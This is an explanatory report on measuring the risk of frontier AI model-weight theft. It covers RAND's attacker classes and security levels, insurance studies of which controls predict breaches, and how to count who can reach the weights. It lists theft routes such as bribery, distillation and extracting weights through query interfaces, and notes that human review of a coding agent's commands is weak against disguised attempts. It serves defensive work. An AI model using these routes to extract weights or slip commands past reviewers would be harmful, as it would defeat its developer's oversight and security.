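# Security Metrics as Key Risk Indicators for Protecting Frontier AI Model Weights

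## What is being protected, and what a risk indicator is

Model weights are the numbers that a machine-learning system adjusts during training and then uses to turn an input into an output. They hold what the model learned from its data, and after training they amount to one very large file. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level, mostly keep the weights of their best models private. Customers send text to the developer's servers and get text back, but never receive the weights. Weight security is the work of keeping the weights from leaving the developer's control. Because it can fail without anyone noticing, a developer's board needs measurements that change when theft becomes more likely. Choosing them takes care, since security teams produce far more numbers than a board can use,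 and most of those numbers measure something other than the risk of theft.

### Why theft of weights is final

The main public study of the problem is by RAND (2024), a non-profit US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. RAND focused on weights because nearly all the expensive work of making a model goes into them. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words; a thousand tokens make about 750 words). Those models are old now, but a copy is worth stealing because running a model costs so much less than training one. A thief would also need computing hardware and the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers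 that the weights fit into. RAND notes that an attacker might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

Frontier weights already took up terabytes in 2024, and RAND expected them to grow. Their size makes a bulk copy easier to notice or block than the theft of a short document. Copying two terabytes out over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. If an egress limit (a cap on how fast data can leave a protected network) holds the thief to ten megabits per second, the same copy takes more than eighteen days, which gives the defender more time to detect it. Most uses of the weights also do not require anyone to read the whole file, so a developer can put a narrow software interface between its staff and the weights.

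None of this matters once a copy is outside the owner's control. The owner still has the original, but the thief can make as many copies as storage allows, and no one can verify that every copy has been deleted. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

A thief also avoids the controls that run on the developer's servers. A developer that serves a model from its own machines can filter what users type and what the model returns, keep logs, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights, so a stolen copy keeps the refusals, but whoever holds the weights can train the model further. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists such fine-tuning, which is further training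 on a small set of examples, among the things an adversary can do with a stolen weight file immediately, without doing its own research.

### Value that leaves by other routes

A rival can benefit from a model without obtaining its weights by using distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. The technique is common and legitimate, and developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In September 2026 the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, issued a joint advisory on such campaigns with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies named six companies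 and said they had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication. CyberScoop reported that the agencies took the scale as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's AI industrial policy. These are accusations by the injured companies and their government. The value of the copying is also disputed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

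The other route is know-how, meaning training recipes, data-cleaning methods and architectural tricks. In 2024, according to Axios, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Know-how is harder to contain than weights, because it generally cannot be isolated as a single digital artifact and some of it can be passed on in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a stolen weight file as immediate, deployable capability, whereas a stolen training method helps with every later model, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

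Weight metrics measure almost nothing about either route. A developer could cut the number of people who can read the weights to five and still lose just as much through fraudulent customer accounts or a researcher who changes jobs. A board that sees only weight indicators should therefore not treat a good reading as evidence that the company's secrets in general are safe. These routes do overlap somewhat with weight theft, though. RAND counts mimicry as a form of theft, so its list of ways to steal weights includes both distillation and model extraction (reconstructing a model by querying it). Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them.

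### Risk, control and performance

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) brings the vocabulary of risk indicators to AI from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It defines a key risk indicator (KRI) as a measurable proxy for a risk, and a key control indicator (KCI) as a measurable proxy for how well a mitigation works. Security teams also report performance metrics, which measure how much work a team does or how quickly.

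Suppose a developer tracks the number of people who can read its weights, the share of access requests that two people approved, and the number of access tickets its security team closed. The number of people is a risk indicator because an attacker could bribe, impersonate or hack any of them. The share with two approvals is a control indicator because it shows whether a safeguard operates as designed, and the number of tickets closed is a performance metric.

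Suppose, using invented figures, that in January 80 people had access to the weights, 70% of access requests had two approvers, and the team closed 150 tickets. In June, 160 people had access, 100% of requests had two approvers, and the team closed 400 tickets. The approval rate and the ticket count improved, but exposure doubled. The higher ticket count is a symptom of the problem, since most of those tickets were access requests that the team granted. A report that led with tickets closed, or even with the approval rate, would have wrongly reassured the board.

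The control indicator also has a weakness, because its denominator includes only requests that went through the approval system. Engineers who can reach a forgotten backup of the weights without filing a request are not counted, so the rate stays at 100% no matter how many of them there are. The gap between the approved list and effective access (everyone and everything that could reach the weights in practice) is large enough to need separate treatment.

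The labels also depend on use. Someone running a programme to reduce access could reasonably call the number of people with access a control indicator, because it shows whether the programme works. The choice of label matters little as long as the people who set a limit agree on whether it caps exposure or requires a minimum standard of protection.

### Pairing a risk threshold with a control threshold

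Campos and colleagues add a rule that connects these definitions. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed, ideally expressed as probability times severity per unit of time. It then sets paired thresholds, so that if the risk indicator reaches a given value, the control indicator must reach a corresponding one. Let R(k, c) be the yearly risk when the risk indicator is at k and the control indicator is at c, and let T be the tolerance. The required control is the smallest c for which R(k, c) ≤ T. Any two of k, c and T determine the third. As k rises, so does the required control, and if the developer cannot reach that level, development stops until it can.

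In their worked example, which they call fictional, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, must maintain security level 3 on RAND's scale to keep the annual risk of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%. (The printed sentence says "below $500M", presumably a slip for "above".) They concede that nobody can yet establish such quantitative links with confidence. They would estimate them by breaking a scenario into steps and asking experts to put a probability on each. They suggest that regulators should ultimately set the risk tolerance, as the US aviation authority does when it allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. When they wrote, no AI developer had stated a tolerance of this kind.

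In this scheme, the main risk indicator is the model's capabilities, and security against theft is a control. When a board asks about theft in particular, theft is itself the risk, the number of people with access is a risk indicator, and two-person approval is a control. The if-then form still applies. For example, if the number of people with access exceeds a set limit, then every session must go through the restricted interface.

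Campos and colleagues want continuous measurements for containment, their word for controls on access to the model. Where no one can supply them, they accept a security level instead, provided that outside auditors check it. Access counts, detection times and patch speeds are candidates for the missing measurements, but judging them requires knowing what the security levels contain.

### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

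RAND's framework starts from a list of 38 attack vectors in nine categories, where a vector is a distinct way to reach the weights or get closer to them. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated or guessing passwords. Others are physical or human, including bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device, and a military takeover. The team kept a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts attested to secret cases of its use.

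It then described five classes of operation in terms of the people, time and money behind them, and defined a security level to match each class. The table pairs each class with examples of safeguards that first appear at the matching level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the full definitions of the classes.

| Attacker class | Rough ceiling on one operation | Typical actors | Level meant to stop it | Safeguards new at that level |
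|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, logs of every sensitive interaction |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3 | Copy-resistant interfaces, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
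| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state resources | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4 | Output limits enforced in hardware, four independent layers |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

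The levels are cumulative but unevenly spaced. The budget ceiling rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. The levels are therefore ranks, and an average such as "SL3.4" across several data centres has no meaning. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" most or all of the operations in its class, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The levels cover insider threats only from SL3 up, so a company can meet SL2 in full without any provision for a dishonest employee, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level.

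To sort safeguards into levels, the team asked experts to score how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The team then put each safeguard in the lowest level where the vector it protects against scored above 1 for the matching class of attacker. By these scores, eight vectors were likely infeasible for the three weaker classes and feasible for OC4 or OC5. The team adjusted these placements after further rounds of consultation.

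The scores are a rough centre of expert opinion, not measured probabilities of theft, and the experts sometimes disagreed sharply. Each score applies to a single attempt against an average technology company with SL1 protection. If one attempt had a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success, so the same score can mean much more danger for a company that attracts dozens of attackers than for one that attracts a single attacker. The experts agreed well on SL1 and SL2 but less on the higher levels. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 safeguards would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the strongest states.

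RAND says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, likewise describes "preliminary" systems that "roughly achieve" each level. A company that says it is at SL3 is therefore claiming to have roughly the safeguards that experts thought adequate against a certain kind of attacker, which does not give the odds of a theft this year. Because the vectors are separate paths to the same file, strength on one does not make up for weakness on another. A forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine can allow a theft even if the company has satisfied many other requirements.

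### Four tests for a candidate indicator

A checklist of safeguards changes perhaps once or twice a year, when an auditor visits. An indicator is useful because it can change between audits, but only if it has certain properties. Four questions help identify those properties.

A risk indicator must be something the developer can measure. Its definition needs to be precise enough that two people working from the same records get the same answer, and its denominator needs to include the cases that are hard to classify. For example, a count of "people with access to the weights" needs to specify whether it includes contractors, cloud administrators, automated processes and anyone who can reset a colleague's password. It also helps if someone outside the team that owns the control can recompute the figure, for the same reason that Campos and colleagues want outside audits of security levels.

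A leading indicator changes while there is still time to act, and a lagging one records harm that has already happened. The distinction matters more than usual for model weights because no one can reverse their loss. Even an accurate count of confirmed thefts gives no warning, because it stays at zero until weights have been stolen. Some metrics are both leading and lagging. The time an intruder spent unnoticed in the payroll system is a lagging indicator for payroll, but a leading indicator of how long a similar intruder might go unnoticed near the weights.

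The hardest test for most candidate indicators is whether there is evidence that they track theft. Known thefts of frontier weights are too few for statistics, and the public record is a biased sample, because many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they knew of never became public. The evidence has to come mostly from breaches of ordinary companies, whose attackers usually wanted money or customer data. Where even that is missing, there may still be a good mechanical argument, such as that fewer people with access means fewer people to bribe, but a board should know whether it is relying on evidence or only on an argument.

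Before anyone starts collecting a metric, someone should be able to name the value that triggers action, who must act and by when. For the access count, this could be a limit of 50 people, with the head of security required to revoke the excess access within a week or explain to the board in writing why not. If no one can specify all three, the metric may still help the security team in its daily work, but it should not be reported to the board.

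## Which security metrics have predicted breaches

Most of the evidence that security metrics predict breaches comes from cyber insurance. Insurance brokers know both what defences each client had and which clients later reported an attack, a combination researchers rarely see. If clients that score poorly on a metric report more attacks, that metric has some predictive value. The claims are largely for ordinary crime, such as ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays), but studies of this data are still the best available test of whether any of the usual metrics predict breaches.

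### Scores taken from outside the company

Bitsight, which sells security ratings, observes companies from the internet without their cooperation. It grades each one from A to F on measures such as out-of-date software and open network ports, then combines the grades into a single rating. In *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* (October 2022), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan tested those grades against its own clients' incidents.

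Bitsight supplied data on 365,000 organisations, but the broker could use only those that had bought cyber cover through it. That left 12,000 organisations and almost 16,000 company-years (one company observed for one year) between 2018 and 2021. Bitsight's *Marsh McLennan Study* (2022), the seller's own summary, still describes all 365,000 as the sample. An incident meant a malicious attack that led the client to notify its insurer or file a claim. The rate was 2.35% a year, so the result is based on roughly 375 incidents.

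Marsh McLennan took each company's scores at the start of a year and then counted incidents during that year, which makes this a fair test of prediction. It summarised each measure with a rank-biserial correlation. For a randomly chosen pair of companies, one that had an incident and one that did not, this is the chance that the victim had the better score minus the chance that the other company did. A value of −1 would mean that victims always scored worse, and 0 would mean that the score carried no information. A measure passed if its whole 95% confidence interval was below zero. The overall rating and 13 of its components passed.

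Patching cadence correlated most strongly with incidents. It combines how many of a company's systems have important known flaws with how quickly the company fixes them. Out-of-date desktop software, unwanted programs on company devices and out-of-date mobile software came next. The overall rating came fifth, because Bitsight's formula gave little weight to the components that predicted best. The rating still separated companies fairly well at the bottom of the scale. Compared with companies rated 750 or above, those between 650 and 700 had 1.5 times the risk of an incident, those between 500 and 650 had 3.2 times, and those below 500 had 4.8 times. Bitsight planned to use the study in revising its formula, so a later rating would need testing on new incidents.

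How well a measure predicts incidents also depends on the type of incident. Marsh McLennan noted that poor patching raised the risk of incidents in general by less than Bitsight had previously found for ransomware alone. Badly configured website encryption, which Bitsight had linked to ransomware, had a weaker link to the broader set of incidents. If the ranking of measures changes between ransomware and incidents in general, there is little reason to expect it to hold for the theft of model weights.

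### Questionnaires and the six-fold figure

An outside scan cannot tell whether anyone is watching the security alerts or who has administrator rights. Marsh McLennan's client questionnaire does ask about these. For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, its analysts matched the answers to claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. They reduced every answer to yes or no, and for each question calculated what they called signal strength:

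signal strength = P(incident | answer "no") ÷ P(incident | answer "yes")

A value of 2 means that companies without the control had incidents at twice the rate of companies with it. The table shows some of the results and the share of companies that had each control.

| Control, as the questionnaire put it | Signal strength | Companies with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce standard settings on systems (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% |
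| Central management of administrator rights on desktops | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on laptops and servers | 2.23 | 82% |
| Security operations centre with alert thresholds and monitoring | 2.19 | 88% |
| Target of 7 days to patch high-severity flaws | 2.19 | 24% |
| Internal phishing tests at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Target of 7 days to patch critical flaws | 1.57 | 53% |

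Marsh McLennan (2023) publicised the result in the first row in a press release, which said that organisations with automated hardening were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. But 96% of companies already had it, so a few incidents among the other 4% could change the ratio considerably. If the overall incident rate published for that year, 9.6%, applies to the same companies, a ratio of 5.58 implies that about 8% of companies with hardening had an incident, against about 45% of those without it. In a sample of 1,000, the group without hardening would be 40 companies with 18 incidents, and four fewer incidents would lower the ratio to about 4.3. Marsh McLennan published neither the number of companies nor a margin of error. Hardening alone is also unlikely to explain the gap, because a company that cannot push standard settings to its own machines probably has many other security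 problems.

Other rows suggest the same difficulty. A seven-day target for fixing critical flaws had a lower signal strength than the same target for high-severity flaws, which are less serious. One explanation is that only 24% of companies aimed to fix high-severity flaws within a week, so those that did were unusually diligent. Companies were also asked only about their target, so one that missed it every month would still have answered yes.

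Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code or a physical key. Two of the three questions about it had ratios of 0.85 and 0.84, meaning companies with the control had slightly more incidents than those without. The likely reasons are chance or that heavily attacked companies adopt it first, since login checks do not attract attackers. Companies that said yes to all three questions did better, with a ratio of 1.44.

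### Did the top control change in 2025?

Marsh McLennan repeated the analysis in 2025 and published much smaller effects. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), the press release for the new study, reports that companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material incident. Each additional 25% of workstations and laptops covered by endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches each machine for signs of an intruder, was associated with a further 10% drop in breach likelihood. Companies whose login checks resist phishing, where an attacker tricks someone into handing over a password or code, were 9% less likely to be breached than companies with weaker checks.

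These are relative reductions, and the absolute reductions are much smaller. If a company has a 5% chance of an incident this year, a 13% reduction lowers it to 4.35% (5% × 0.87). That is 0.65 percentage points, or about one incident avoided per year for every 154 such companies. Going from 75% to 100% EDR coverage would lower the same 5% to 4.5%. The reductions can't simply be multiplied together. Marsh McLennan warned in 2023 that it had tested each control separately and that companies tend to adopt controls together, so much of the apparent benefit of one control overlaps with that of another.

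Network hardening apparently kept first place in Marsh McLennan's 2025 ranking of cybersecurity controls, despite a widespread impression that year that response planning had replaced it. *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), a trade-press article in Risk & Insurance, made that claim in a subheading. Marsh McLennan's original release, issued on 27 August 2025, ranked response planning fourth, behind EDR, monitoring and staff training, and did not mention hardening. The version now on Marsh's website adds network hardening in first place and moves response planning to fifth. A reprint dated 1 September already has the longer list, so the company seems to have corrected an omission within days.

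The order below it did change, and much of that came from changes in method. Response planning could not have ranked in 2023, because that study covered only controls that Marsh McLennan expected to affect how often incidents happen, and the company had classed planning as a way to limit the damage afterwards. Central management of administrator rights, second in 2023, is not among the five controls named in the 2025 release. According to Insurance Portal's *Cyber security controls to implement to respond quickly to attacks*, Marsh also updates the questions as threats evolve. Many more companies also adopted the basic controls between the two studies.

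A board that tracked the "top five controls" from such a ranking would therefore have changed its indicators for reasons unrelated to its organization's risk.

### Having a control and deploying it everywhere

Risk & Insurance reported that between 2023 and 2025 the share of companies using EDR rose from 82% to 91%, and the share with a target time for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%. Yes-or-no questions are of little use for comparing companies when nearly all of them answer yes. In the 2025 study, questions about how thoroughly companies had deployed the same tools were more informative. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reported that EDR did better when it automatically blocked suspicious activity than when it only reported it, and that a monitoring centre helped more if it ran around the clock and kept improving its detection rules.

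*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024), the main review of the field, collected 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from universities, that compared real organisations' controls with what later happened to those organisations. Woods and Seymour could not pool the studies' 128 coefficients because the measures were incompatible, so they looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top in the studies that included them. Reducing the attack surface (the set of systems and services that an attacker can reach) came first and patching speed second. How an organisation implemented a control mattered more than whether it had the control.

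Multifactor authentication shows how large that difference can be. Woods and Seymour cite a study of Microsoft accounts in which it cut the risk of compromise by 99%. That figure is for accounts that have it, while the 1.44 in Marsh McLennan's 2023 study is for companies that say they have it. One explanation for the difference is that some companies' rollouts had gaps, since an attacker needs only one account or machine that the rollout missed.

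This favours coverage over adoption as an indicator, such as the share of machines with EDR in blocking mode or the share of accounts that need a physical key. An incomplete inventory can overstate coverage, however. If a developer's inventory lists 2,000 machines and 1,960 have EDR, measured coverage is 98%. If another 100 research servers are missing from the inventory and have no EDR, true coverage is about 93%, and the missing servers may well be the ones that hold weights. Marsh McLennan's 10% per step describes laptops and workstations across whole companies and treats all machines alike, and nobody has published a comparable figure for servers that hold weights.

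### Size predicts more than most controls

Some academic researchers have tried to forecast incidents directly. In 2015 Yang Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on 258 features of organisations' networks that an outsider can measure, such as misconfigured servers and spam coming from their addresses. Tested on publicly reported incidents, it caught 90% of the victims and wrongly flagged 10% of the other organisations, so most of its alarms would be false where breaches are rare. RiskTeller, a system that Bilge, Han and Dell'Amico presented in 2017, predicted infections of individual machines from internal records that a security vendor provided. Woods and Seymour point out that an infected device is a weaker outcome than an insurance claim, since the security team may clean it before any data leaves.

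Several studies suggest that exposure matters more than any particular defence. Woods and Seymour describe research on web hosting companies in which the number of internet addresses and domains explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A reinsurance broker found that revenue was the best single predictor of claims. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025), an analysis of Canadian businesses, found that large firms were 5.7 percentage points more likely to have an incident and that no individual protective technology made a statistically significant difference. The technologies may still help, because a survey can miss a real but modest effect, and firms that expect attacks buy more protection, which can hide its benefit.

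The results look better in studies that follow the same organisations over time. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) compared 15 organisations before and after they adopted a framework for measuring their exposure and scoring how likely an attack was. Incidents fell by 35% on average, but by only 4% to 9% in the four financial firms, probably because those firms already had strong controls. The sample is small, and incidents might have fallen without the framework. The financial firms, which gained least, are the most similar to a frontier developer because they have money and expert staff.

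### How far to trust these results

The main weakness of this evidence is that well-run companies tend to be good at everything. Woods and Seymour give an example from ransomware cases, in which organisations with multifactor authentication paid the ransom 69% of the time, against 81% for those without it. Multifactor authentication doesn't help a company restore its files, so it was probably a marker of general competence, and competent companies more often recover without paying. The 13% for response exercises may have the same explanation. Marsh suggests that planning works partly by encouraging good habits and better controls elsewhere, so a company that added an annual exercise and changed nothing else might not get the full 13%.

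Confounding can also make strong defences look harmful in a simple comparison. Financial firms, for example, have strong defences but suffer many attacks because attackers target them. The 2023 study tested each control separately, without adjusting for size, industry or other controls, so its ranking could contain errors in both directions.

The questionnaire answers are self-reported by people who want insurance. Marsh McLennan told clients that a deficiency in any of its twelve key control areas raised the risk of being refused cover, so some of the "yes" answers must overstate the controls in place. Outside scans avoid this problem but cover only internet-facing systems. Woods and Seymour call the result a searchlight effect, in which researchers have studied the controls they could easily measure. We can therefore infer little about whether an internal control works from a lack of evidence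 for it.

An incident also has to be discovered before anyone can count it. Victims learn of ransomware because the criminals demand payment, but someone may copy a file without being noticed for years, or ever. Companies with poor monitoring are the least likely to notice, so fewer of their incidents appear in the data, which makes good monitoring look less useful than it is. Pain and Romanosky (2026) note in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* that many attacks go unreported. For model weights, missing incidents are the most serious gap, because the data largely leave out the undetected copying that developers fear most.

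Commercial interests are another reason for caution. Bitsight sells the ratings that the 2022 study supported. Marsh McLennan ran the analysis without giving Bitsight access to its incident data, which is a safeguard, but it sells insurance and security advice itself. Woods and Seymour are both affiliated with Coalition, a cyber insurer whose claims data appear in their review, and they acknowledge that none of the industry studies went through ordinary peer review. However, the controls that ranked highest, such as prompt patching and careful configuration, are mostly work that a company's own staff can do, and a review biased towards selling products would have had a different result.

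The review also lists patching cadence second in the 2022 Bitsight study, behind the overall rating, but the study ranked patching first and the rating fifth. Errors like this are easy to make with proprietary studies that few people can rerun, so a developer should check the original study before citing a ranking to its board.

The more recent evidence concerns insurers more than individual controls. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI, compares insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums paid out on claims. The best quarter of US cyber insurers had loss ratios more than 20% below the market's, which the paper attributes partly to the controls they require and the advice they give. It concedes that scholars are generally sceptical, and an insurer can also get a low loss ratio by picking safer clients. Pain and Romanosky say that insurers still struggle to tell clients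 apart by risk. Insurers have the most claims data and a direct financial interest in measuring risk well, so a developer has reason to be modest about its own scores.

### What carries over to a few targeted developers

An ordinary criminal can choose among thousands of companies and tends to pick an easy one. Being better defended than other companies therefore helps, and this effect probably explains part of what the insurance data measure. A thief who wants a particular model can attack only the one company that holds it, or a few if several hold copies, so above-average security gives much less protection. Woods and Seymour cite a study of Google data in which login prompts on a user's device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing but only 76% of targeted ones, so targeted attacks got through four times as often.

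The developers also cannot collect enough data of their own to tell whether an effect this small is real. Detecting the 13% relative reduction, from 5% to 4.35%, would take about 16,500 company-years with the control and as many without it. That figure comes from the standard formula for comparing two proportions, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Ten developers would need more than three thousand years to supply that much data.

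The direction of an effect carries over best to AI developers when there is also a technical reason for it. Spies and criminals can both exploit an unpatched server or hide on an unmonitored machine. Patch speed, unnecessary exposed services and EDR coverage are therefore reasonable control indicators for a developer, each with a minimum standard. The published ratios should not be used to estimate the chance of theft, because they come from detected incidents at companies of every kind and involve a different kind of attacker.

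An outside rating is even weaker evidence about the security of model weights. It reflects web servers, encryption settings and infected office machines, while a developer should keep its weights on systems that no outside scan can reach. A low rating would suggest that the company maintains its systems poorly, but a high one is almost no evidence that the weights are secure.

None of these studies tested whether the number of people who can read a particular file predicts breaches, or whether a cap on outgoing data stops a thief, though these measurements are among the most specific to weights. The closest is the 2023 question about managing administrator rights on desktops, which had a signal strength of 2.92 but concerns who controls a computer. The case for counting the people and systems that can reach the weights therefore rests on the mechanical argument alone.

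## Counting who and what can reach the weights

The number of people and programs that can reach the weights is a leading indicator because it rises on the day a developer grants access, possibly long before anyone abuses that access. Producing a meaningful count takes some work.

### Listing copies, permissions and indirect routes

The count starts with copies of the weights, because each access list applies to a particular file on a particular system. RAND names five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on trained models, internal use, public service to customers, and installations that another organisation runs. The count should also include backups, intermediate versions saved during training, and compressed copies. Versions that keep only four bits of each weight still perform decently, according to RAND, and for some designs even a quarter of the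 weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. A search for files of the original size would miss both compressed and partial copies.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how long the list can get. In February 2026, customers could use Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, through Anthropic's own service and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Versions of Claude for national security work ran in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Each service may hold copies of the weights in many data centres, so a count of services may understate the number of copies.

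For each copy, the developer then records who may run the model, read the weights, copy them, or administer the system that holds them. The software's names for these permissions don't reliably show what a user can do. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight by its position, which a user can call repeatedly to get every weight. Another is a function that runs the model against any scoring formula the user supplies and returns the score, which an engineer could use to extract the weights. Anyone who can call either function can in effect read the weights.

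Next come the people and programs that a staff list leaves out:

- Service accounts, the logins that programs use. They load weights onto serving machines and make backups.
- AI agents. An agent that works under an engineer's login has that engineer's access.
- Contractors and outside testers. At SL3, RAND wants outside red-teamers to receive employee credentials, so they count for as long as the credentials work.
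- Data-centre staff, who can touch the machines.

Whether data-centre staff can reach the weights depends on the hardware. A machine normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, so someone with physical access can try to read them from its memory. Confidential computing keeps data inside a protected part of the chip while the chip works on it. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was a strategic next step, but in 2024 the version available on AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. The count should include technicians who can open the machines until the developer has evidence that its own hardware protects against such attacks.

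The developer counts indirect routes last, and these can add the most people. RAND puts code that can access the weights, and any code or settings that affect the system's security, in the same sensitive category as direct access. To trace these routes, the developer draws a diagram of every account, machine and copy of the weights, with an arrow wherever control of one gives control of another, then follows the arrows backwards from each copy.

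A hypothetical company has 40 people on its approved list. Six cloud administrators are not on the list but can add themselves to it. Ten help-desk staff can reset the administrators' logins. The key for the service account that loads the weights is stored in a code repository that 70 engineers can read, 30 of whom are already counted. Effective access is 40 + 6 + 10 + 40 = 96 people, plus the service account.

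### Permanent and temporary access

Approved access covers everyone deliberately authorised, and effective access covers everyone the tracing finds. Either can be permanent, which works at any hour without a request, or temporary, which expires. RAND recommends that nobody have permanent access at SL3.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system of temporary access. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason, and a second person must approve the request when it is made. The permission then expires automatically.

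Temporary access can be measured by how many people have it at once or by how many can request it. If 200 people may request access and each uses it for four hours a week, about five have it at any moment (200 × 4 ÷ 168). If a thief steals a live session, the relevant count is five, but all 200 are potential targets for bribery or impersonation because any of them can file a request. A developer that moves from permanent to temporary access and reports only the smaller count will show a fall of more than 97%, although the number of people a thief could usefully bribe has not changed.

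### What the number implies

Let *p* be the chance that an attacker gains control of a given holder within a year, and *n* the number of holders. If these events are independent, the chance that the attacker gains control of at least one holder that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Nobody has published a measured *p* for people with access to model weights, so I use 0.1% only as an illustration. At that value, the chance is 4.9% a year with 50 holders and 39% with 500.

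Two-person approval lowers the risk because an attacker must control two holders instead of one. Fifty people form 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pairs, and the chance of controlling both members of a given pair is 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million. The chance of controlling at least one pair is therefore about 0.12% a year, roughly a fortieth of the chance without the rule.

| Who can reach the weights | Yearly chance that an attacker controls enough people |
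|---|---|
| 50 people, each able to act alone | 4.9% |
| 500 people, each able to act alone | 39% |
| 50 people, two needed | 0.12% |
| 500 people, two needed | 9.0% |
| 50 people, two needed, but 5 of them can act alone | 0.6% |

Cutting headcount reduces risk by a larger factor when a company has an approval rule. Going from 500 people to 50 cuts the risk by a factor of eight without the rule and by a factor of about 76 with it, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people.

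The 0.12% figure holds only if compromises are independent, and they often won't be. One phishing campaign can catch several colleagues, a flaw in the login system can expose everybody, and a dishonest employee can talk a friend into approving a request. RAND addresses part of this at SL4 by requiring any change to the code that handles the weights to wait at least 24 hours before it takes effect. Without the delay, an attacker who controlled several employees' devices could propose a change and approve it overnight.

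The figure also assumes that nobody can bypass the rule. In the last row of the table, five administrators who can grant themselves access raise the risk fivefold. RAND warns about systems that let a user force a change through, or open the files without using the tool that asks for approval. The number of people who can act alone is therefore more useful to a board than the total headcount, and its target should be zero.

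Careless approvers weaken the rule in a similar way. If they approve one fraudulent request in ten, a single compromised holder is sometimes enough, and the 0.12% rises to about 0.6%. Anthropic has some evidence of such carelessness among employees who review commands that its coding agent wants to run. Their review "appears to be weak against even simple attempts" at disguise, probably because almost nothing they see is malicious. Approvers who see almost only honest requests for weights are in much the same position, though Anthropic published no similar finding about them. The security team can measure the problem by sending approvers fake requests and recording how many they refuse.

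The results also depend heavily on *p*. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% increases the figure for 50 people with two-person approval from 0.12% to 8.9%. These are the chances that an attacker controls the right people, and the attacker would still have to get the file past egress limits and monitoring. The formula is good for comparing arrangements within one company, but the company should not present its output to the board as the probability of theft.

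### RAND's limits on people and copies

RAND's requirements on access and copies tighten with each level.

| Level | Who may have access | Where copies may be |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Relevant groups of employees, each person with their own account | Mostly in the data centres of standard cloud providers |
| SL2 | Relevant employees, including the whole development team, using hardware keys | On servers only, never on laptops; the developer blocks stray copies or searches for them regularly |
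| SL3 | At most 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the kind of access; no outside service | In a few centrally managed places, on machines that run nothing less secure |
| SL4 | No third parties; no one or two people can physically reach the machines without further approval | In setups physically separate from the outside world |
| SL5 | Nobody works on the system alone, and nobody can recover a lost key | On a completely isolated network, or in special devices that cannot output the weights |

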